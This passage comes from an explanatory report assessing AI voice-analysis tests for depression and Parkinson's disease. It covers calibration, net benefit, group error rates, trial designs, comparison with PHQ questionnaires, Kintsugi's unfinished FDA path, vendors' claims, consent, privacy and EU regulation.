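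Correlation between errors has the opposite effect if a clinic tests people every year and investigates any positive result. With independent errors, 41% of healthy people would have at least one false alarm in five years. With perfectly correlated errors, the same 10% would have a false alarm every year, and a doctor who had already examined them could ignore the later ones.

### Calibration

A cut-off reduces a model's score to a yes or a no. Doctors could make more use of the score itself if it were a reliable probability. A model is calibrated if, among people whom it gives a 70% probability of depression, about 70% are depressed. Here is an invented example with 100 people:

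| Model's probability | People | Depressed | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 12 | 24% | 4 points |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of people in each row: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 5 percentage points. Norbury and colleagues report an error of 1.8 points for depression, after adjusting their model's probabilities using data from separate participants.

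A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell who is depressed. In the example, 40 of the 100 people are depressed, so giving everyone a probability of 40% would produce a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a model is calibrated where 30% of people are depressed and a clinic uses it where 10% are, the clinic needs to multiply the model's predicted odds by (0.10/0.90)/(0.30/0.70), or 0.26. A reported probability of 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, would become 44%. This correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. If the microphones or patients differ too, the clinic needs local data to recalibrate the model.

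### Net benefit

Predictive values do not show whether a test is worth using, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit puts both on one scale. It starts from a threshold probability, *t*, at which a doctor would be equally willing to investigate a patient or leave them alone. With *N* people tested,

net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

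If a doctor would investigate anyone whose probability of illness is above 10%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so finding one case is worth nine false alarms. For the depression test at 10% prevalence, the net benefit is (82 − 135/9)/1,000, or 67 per 1,000, which is equivalent to finding 67 depressed people per 1,000 tested with no false alarms. Investigating everyone would give (100 − 900/9)/1,000, which is zero, the same as investigating nobody.

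The PHQ-9, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, would have a net benefit of 70 per 1,000 on the same basis. So even if the pooled voice figures held in practice, the voice test would do slightly worse than the existing questionnaire. Net benefit doesn't include the effort of testing, and counting it might favour a voice test that runs during an ordinary conversation.

For the Parkinson's test at 1% prevalence, the net benefit at the same 10% threshold is (90 − 990/9)/10,000, or −20 per 10,000. Screening would be worse than doing nothing, because a person who tests positive has only an 8% probability of the disease, which is below the threshold. For a doctor with a threshold of 5%, who accepts 19 false alarms for each case found, the net benefit would be 38 per 10,000. The right threshold depends on the next step, and can be low for a short questionnaire but should be higher for a scan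 with a radioactive tracer.

Norbury and colleagues suggest using decision curve analysis to choose cut-offs. This method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with the net benefit of investigating everyone or nobody.

### Error rates across groups

A single cut-off can produce far more false alarms in one group than in another. Among people without depression, the tool that Mazur and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 31% of women and 16% of men. The next table combines the tool's error rates for each sex with the prevalence that Brody and Hughes report, 16.0% for women and 10.1% for men. It excludes undecided results.

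| Per 1,000 people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 160 | 101 |
| True positives | 118 | 60 |
| False negatives | 42 | 41 |
| False positives | 261 | 145 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 29% |

The test would give women almost twice as many false alarms and would be more likely to miss depression in a depressed man than in a depressed woman. A positive result would still be about equally likely to be correct for both sexes. Separate cut-offs could bring the error rates closer together, but men's positive results would then be correct less often than women's, because depression is less common in men. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity for men as for women, only 21% of men's positive results would be correct.

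Mazur and colleagues also give results by age and ethnicity:

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| 60 or over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 0.50 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 77.5% | 0.45 |
| Black or African American | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.48 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 80.3% | 68.6% | 0.49 |
| White | 70.7% | 72.8% | 0.44 |

As with the two sexes, Youden's J varies much less than sensitivity or specificity, so most of the differences seem to come from where the cut-off falls. Some may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the smaller groups are up to 18 points wide.

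Norbury and colleagues compared groups on the share of cases the model caught and the share of false alarms, and reported the larger of the two gaps. For depression, this gap was 11 percentage points between the sexes, 10 between people under and over 35, and 9 between people with British accents and those with other accents, mostly American. It was only 2 points between white participants and all others. For anxiety, which the same model predicts, the gap between the sexes was 25 points because the model caught a larger share of the women with anxiety than of the men.

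These results provide little evidence about people speaking a second language. The Kintsugi recordings were all in English, and Norbury and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. Someone who pauses to find a word in a foreign language could sound like a depressed native speaker, and neither study can show how often that would cause a false alarm.

Poverty may also affect accuracy. Karlin and colleagues grouped health plan members by the social vulnerability of their neighbourhood, an index of factors such as poverty, unemployment and crowded housing. Agreement between predicted and actual PHQ-8 scores fell steadily from 0.61 in the least vulnerable group to 0.44 in the most vulnerable, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points. The most vulnerable group had only 51 people, but agreement was also lowest, at 0.46, among the 102 people in that category in the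 development data. If the pattern is real, the model is least accurate in the neighbourhoods where depression is probably most common.

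## What clinical use would require, and where products stand

A voice test that predicts well can still be useless to a clinic that can get the same information more cheaply or has little to offer the people the test identifies. Before adopting a test, a health service needs to know three things, each of which takes a different kind of study: whether the test measures what its maker says it does, whether it gives clinicians new information, and whether patients end up better off.

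### Accuracy, added value and benefit

An accuracy study for a screening test enrols people without a known diagnosis as they arrive at the kind of clinic that would use the test. Everyone takes both the voice test and the reference standard, which is given by someone who doesn't know the voice result. Kintsugi, the company whose tool Mazur and colleagues tested on volunteers, planned a study with some of these features. According to *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the company would compare the tool's output with clinicians' diagnoses in up to 1,000 English-speaking American adults. The clinicians would use the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), a stronger reference standard than a questionnaire.

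Another copy of the entry, at Syfrah, gives the target as a lower bound of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. If the observed sensitivity were 75%, the study would need more than 300 depressed participants to keep the 95% confidence interval above 70%. The target covers only people for whom the device gives a result, so the device could meet it even if many other people's results were undecided. The entry lists an analysis of undecided results as a secondary outcome.

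Parkinson's disease is harder to study this way because it is rare. Among 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would clear 8,920, including ten who have it. Neurologists could examine everyone the test flags, but examining everyone it clears would be impractical. If they examine a random tenth of those cleared, they will find one missed case on average. There is about a 35% chance that they will find none, in which case the estimated sensitivity will be 100%. If they find two, each will count as ten missed cases, and the estimate will be 90/110, or 82%. Following everyone's medical records for several years would give a steadier estimate and correct some early misdiagnoses.

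How much a voice score adds depends on what the clinician already knows. Investigators can measure this by predicting the diagnosis from age, sex, medical history and a short questionnaire, then checking how much the voice score improves the prediction in the same patients. They also need to have doctors judge cases with and without the score, because a doctor may ignore a correct result or trust a wrong one. The University of Ottawa's *eCONSULT+ Project*, a partnership with the Swiss company Virtuosis AI, uses simulated teleconsultations to study whether data from an AI system supports doctors' reasoning. Simulations can show whether doctors change their minds, but not whether patients benefit.

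A randomised trial is needed to show that voice screening benefits patients. Investigators exclude people already in treatment, randomly assign the rest to voice screening or usual care before anyone takes the test, and offer both groups the same treatment. Months later, interviewers who don't know who was in which group measure everyone's symptoms. Counting new diagnoses is not enough, because screening can raise that number through false alarms and mild cases that would have cleared up anyway. A third group that answers a questionnaire would show whether the voice test is worth using where people could be asked about their symptoms instead.

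The trial has to be large because most participants have nothing to gain. Suppose that 10% of people would be depressed at the end of the trial under usual care. Screening flags 82% of them, half of those start a treatment they would otherwise have missed, and one in five of these recovers because of it. That is about eight people per 1,000, so the share who are depressed falls from 10% to 9.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

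*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives about 21,000. A more efficient design tests everyone, tells doctors the results in only one of the groups, and follows only the people who test positive. With a specificity of 85%, the shares to compare are then 38% and 34%. About 2,650 positive results per group would be enough, which means testing about 12,000 people in each. The drawback is that doctors in the comparison group never learn of the positive results.

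Mazur, Norbury, Karlin and their colleagues all measured accuracy, and Kintsugi designed its pivotal study without a comparison group, so none of these studies can show whether voice screening helps patients.

### Reporting standards

Readers can judge a study only if its investigators describe it fully. Two recent guidelines list what investigators should report, and a companion tool helps readers assess the published study.

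| Name | Used for | Content |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | 40 items, including how investigators obtained and divided the data, how they evaluated the AI, and whether it is fair to different groups |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting the development or testing of prediction models | 27 items, including sample size, missing data, performance, fairness, and access to data and code |
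| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation | 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, covering participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis |

Better reporting would settle some disputes about published results, such as whether the same speakers appeared in both training and test data in the papers that Danylenko and Unold could not judge. But a fully reported study can still be badly designed. If a paper openly describes a random split of recordings, a reader using PROBAST+AI should still judge the result to be at high risk of bias.

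None of the three is specific to voice. In *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI* (2026), the Luxembourg Institute of Health announced an international framework of standards for vocal biomarkers, which are measurable features of speech that may indicate illness.

### Questionnaires for depression

The main alternative to a voice test for depression is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that is free to use. The shorter PHQ-2 consists of its first two questions, about loss of interest and low mood, and is scored from 0 to 6. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination With the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 100 studies to measure its accuracy. The table uses that paper's results, measured against semi-structured interviews, along with the PHQ-9 figures of Negeri and colleagues and the pooled voice figures of Liu and colleagues. It assumes that 10% of people have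 major depression.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-2, score of 2 or more | 91% | 67% | 388 | 23% |
| PHQ-2, score of 3 or more | 72% | 85% | 207 | 35% |
| PHQ-9, score of 10 or more | 85% | 85% | 220 | 39% |
| PHQ-2 of 2 or more, then PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 82% | 87% | 199 | 41% |
| Voice, pooled deep-learning studies | 82% | 85% | 217 | 38% |

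Asking 1,000 people two questions, and asking the 388 who need them seven more, does slightly better than the voice tests. This takes about 4,700 answers, roughly half as many as giving everyone the full PHQ-9. The comparison favors the voice tests, because data leakage may have inflated some of the pooled results and voice models often do worse on new corpora.

A questionnaire can also alert a doctor to an emergency, such as when a patient reports thoughts of death or self-harm on the ninth question of the PHQ-9. A single voice score does not show which symptoms a person has.

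Health authorities disagree about whether screening for depression is worthwhile even with questionnaires. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended in 2023 that doctors screen all adults, while the UK National Screening Committee has advised against a national programme. The disagreement is partly about the trials, some of which combined screening with extra support for patients or staff, making it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the screening. A voice test would face the same difficulty, since finding depressed people helps only if treatment follows.

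### Early detection of Parkinson's disease

No treatment has been proven to slow Parkinson's disease, so finding it earlier does not by itself change its course. An earlier diagnosis can still help, because levodopa and physiotherapy can relieve symptoms that a patient may have put down to age. Constipation, poor sleep and depression often accompany the disease and are also treatable. Some people want to know what is wrong even without a cure, but others would rather not spend extra years knowing. A screening programme would therefore have to ask people beforehand whether they want to be told.

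The case for early detection is stronger in drug research. A drug that protects nerve cells has the most to protect before many of them have died, so investigators want to recruit people who are about to fall ill. At the rate of new diagnoses among Americans aged 65 or over in Medicare, they would need to enrol about 47,000 people to include 100 who will be diagnosed within a year. If a voice test could detect the disease at that stage with 90% sensitivity and specificity, they could record about 53,000 people and enrol only the roughly 5,300 who test positive. That is still too many for most drug trials, so a further step could narrow the group using an alpha-synuclein assay or a check for other risk markers, such as a lost sense of smell or REM sleep behaviour disorder.

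A false alarm also does less harm here than in ordinary care, provided that volunteers know they are taking part in research and that a positive result only leads to another test. The weak point is the assumption that the disease can be detected from voice a year before diagnosis, which tests on already diagnosed patients cannot establish.

### The case for voice tools

A questionnaire can only identify patients who are given it. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the slides for a presentation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Chang, Kintsugi's founder and chief executive, said that less than 4% of American primary care visits include mental health screening. Kintsugi's tool needed only 20 seconds of speech and could run during a telehealth visit or a care-management call. Chang accepted that 35% of results would be undecided, but argued that usable results from the other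 65% would still be a 15-fold increase over current screening.

The argument has some merit. Suppose the tool had a sensitivity of 75% among people with a definite result, and undecided results were equally common in people with and without depression. It would flag 0.65 × 0.75, or 49%, of depressed patients. Giving the PHQ-9 at 4% of visits would catch about 3% of the depressed patients who attend. But the 15-fold figure assumes that clinics would run the tool at every visit while rarely giving questionnaires, and it counts wrong results as usable. The share of patients screened in a year must also be higher than the share of visits that include screening, because few people need screening at every visit.

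Some people play down their symptoms on a questionnaire or do not recognise them as depression. A voice test might find these people because it does not depend on what they report, but a model trained on PHQ-8 labels learns from examples in which they count as healthy. Developers who want to show that a voice test can find them need other labels, such as diagnoses from clinicians who also talk to relatives or follow patients over time.

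Voice analysis may be better suited to monitoring than to screening. Patients tire of filling in the same form every week, while a short call can be part of ordinary follow-up. The system can also compare a patient's speech with their earlier recordings, which can keep it from mistaking a naturally slow speaker for a depressed one. Developers would still have to show that the system detects changes in a patient's condition rather than repeating the patient's old label.

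Analysing another recording costs very little once the software exists, but somebody has to assess the people it flags, which makes the total cost of screening harder to judge. The slides also report a 19-fold return on investment at Dreavita, a behavioural health platform, where clinicians described the tool as a "sixth sense". That is a customer's testimonial, and the slides describe no comparison group.

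### Harms and consent

After a false alarm, someone may spend a few minutes on a questionnaire or wait several months for a neurologist, and a suspected diagnosis may stay in their medical record. The harm from false reassurance is less visible. Someone who feels unwell but gets a negative result may put off seeing a doctor, and a doctor may stop asking about symptoms.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records similar concerns about digital mental health diagnostics. An FDA official said the risks include inaccurate outputs, misinterpretation, delayed detection of a crisis and inappropriate treatment decisions, while the benefits include better access and earlier assessment.

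Voice analysis that is "invisible to the patient", as Chang's slides describe it, is convenient but makes consent difficult. Patients who don't know about the analysis can't refuse it or explain that their voice is flat because of a cold or a bad night. Callers who hear only a general notice that a company may record calls don't learn that software will look for signs of mental illness, or whether an insurer or employer will see the result. Meaningful consent would require giving people that information before the recording starts and offering the same care to those who decline.

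Asking openly may put some people off. Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023) reports that Limbic, another company in the field, considered speech analysis but rejected it. The company worried that having to enable a microphone or have sensitive thoughts recorded could keep people from seeking treatment. A voice test that deters depressed people from calling could leave them worse off than no test.

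Recordings also carry privacy risks. *What your voice gives away* (2026), from EPFL, the Swiss university where Virtuosis began, notes that voice data can be used for both diagnosis and identity theft, and that people cannot change their voice as easily as a password. Storing only the measurements a model needs would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some of these measurements, such as wav2vec 2.0's output, can identify speakers very well.

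Research on other diseases has raised the same issues. Stefanie Köhler presented an automated telephone system for the early detection of Alzheimer's disease at a German congress in September 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *Phonebots listen out for Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the system was usable, but that meaningful consent, privacy, fairness and human support must remain central. Consent needs particular care because Alzheimer's can impair a person's ability to give it, as Parkinson's disease can in its later stages.

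### What happened to Kintsugi

Kintsugi tried to get its depression test through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent already on the market. Chang's slides list four preparatory meetings with the agency:

| Year | Subjects discussed |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Suitability of the De Novo pathway, and the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use, reference standard, pilot results and design of the pivotal study |
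| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, statistical plan, and how experts would settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Clinical usefulness, and studies of precision and of how people use the device |

In November 2025, Chang told the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee that long regulatory cycles and uncertain payment were holding companies back. Kintsugi closed a few months later. In an undated letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang wrote that the company was ending commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source, after spending $30 million.

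The company's own wording leaves the status of its application unclear. The letter says it "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", and the slides mention a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission". But the FDA's summary of the November meeting calls the submission "upcoming", and Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that the company never filed it. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) also reports that Kintsugi failed to secure clearance in time. The evidence therefore indicates that the FDA neither authorised nor rejected the test.

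The slides also leave unclear how accurate the tool was. They describe it as validated in a prospective, double-blind pivotal study and mention lower bounds of 75% for sensitivity and specificity, but they present the 75% as what a model would achieve "if" it matched the SCID-5 perfectly. Next to that figure, they give a kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the DSM-5 field trials found the same value of 0.28 when two clinicians separately assessed patients for major depression. Those clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, so the figure probably understates how well they would agree using the SCID-5.

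Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, blames the cost of getting to market and puts Kintsugi's regulatory spending at $16 million over four years. It also notes that authorisation did not save other digital health companies. Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt despite having three authorised products, because regulators and insurers want different evidence. The FDA assesses controlled studies of safety and performance, while insurers want to know whether a product improves care or lowers costs in ordinary practice. Innolitics proposes a smaller study before authorisation and continuous data collection afterwards.

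Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued at the advisory committee meeting against relying on evidence gathered after approval, warning that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He was speaking about generative AI for mental health, but the objection also applies to voice screening, because a company that already has customers has less reason to run a trial that might show no benefit. A sensible compromise would be to make continued authorisation depend on completing such a trial by a fixed date.

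The closure may help research because other teams can now test the released models on their own recordings, without the company's involvement, and provide the external validation the models lacked.

### Authorised products and marketed claims

According to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of them generative AI for a mental health condition. The list could still include an authorised voice test, because a program that sorts recordings into two groups is not generative AI. At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA's examples of authorised mental health diagnostics were aids for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnosing autism. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (January 2026) described voice analysis for mental illness as "not yet ready for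 use in practice".

Regulatory designations and registrations mean less than authorisation. Linus Health advertises that its speech platform has an FDA Breakthrough Device designation for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and is registered as a computerised cognitive assessment aid. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, and registration puts a device on record. Neither is a finding that the device works, and neither concerns depression or Parkinson's disease.

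Companies can also avoid review by selling a product for "general wellness" or stating that it is not for diagnosis. Innolitics complains that this rewards companies that skip the studies. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee that the result is a grey area, where companies market products one way and people use them as mental health tools. A "stress score" can therefore reach users with much less evidence than a depression test, even if both come from the same network.

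Virtuosis makes some of the broadest claims. Its co-founder Lara Gervaise told the news agency EFE in June 2026 that the company's technology evaluates voice patterns associated with depression, anxiety, Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and diabetes (Montañez Romero, 2026, *La IA puede detectar posibles problemas de salud analizando la voz humana*). Recordings last about 30 seconds, and people can use the product to screen themselves. *Virtuosis AI*, a company profile from Wearable Technologies, describes the models as "clinically validated" and reports more than a million voice checks. The number of checks does not measure accuracy, and "clinically validated" could mean anything from testing on a random split of one small corpus to a large external study.

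Strategy& Insider's *Detecting disease in seconds of speech*, a podcast episode with the founders, raises the number of conditions to as many as 25. Testing for more conditions makes a false alarm more likely. If each test had a specificity of 90% and the errors were independent, a person with none of the conditions would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of at least one false alarm. Even with a specificity of 99%, the chance would be 22%. Real errors overlap, which lowers these figures, but a buyer would need to see how many healthy people have no false alarms across all the tests.

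The British company thymia is unusual in having published a large study of its own. Speechmatics' *AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice* (2026) advertises a joint platform with thymia that identifies more than 30 health signals in natural speech, including symptoms of depression, type 2 diabetes and driver impairment. Thymia's study, by Norbury and colleagues, supports a narrower claim, because its volunteers read a fable aloud and described their recent mood. Fifteen seconds of a call about an electricity bill would not include the reading task and would probably include little about mood, so the study's accuracy does not carry over to such calls.

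In the European Union, the manufacturer of a medical device declares its intended purpose. For most software that informs diagnosis, an independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a central agency, checks the evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. The podcast description calls Virtuosis a "CE-certified medical device", but a CE mark applies only to the declared purpose. A mark for monitoring general wellbeing, for example, would not support a claim to detect Parkinson's disease. A clinic should ask for the certificate and the exact purpose it covers.

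Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who analyses staff calls for signs of distress could therefore break the law, depending on what the product infers and why. The Act also treats AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, checks on training data and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.
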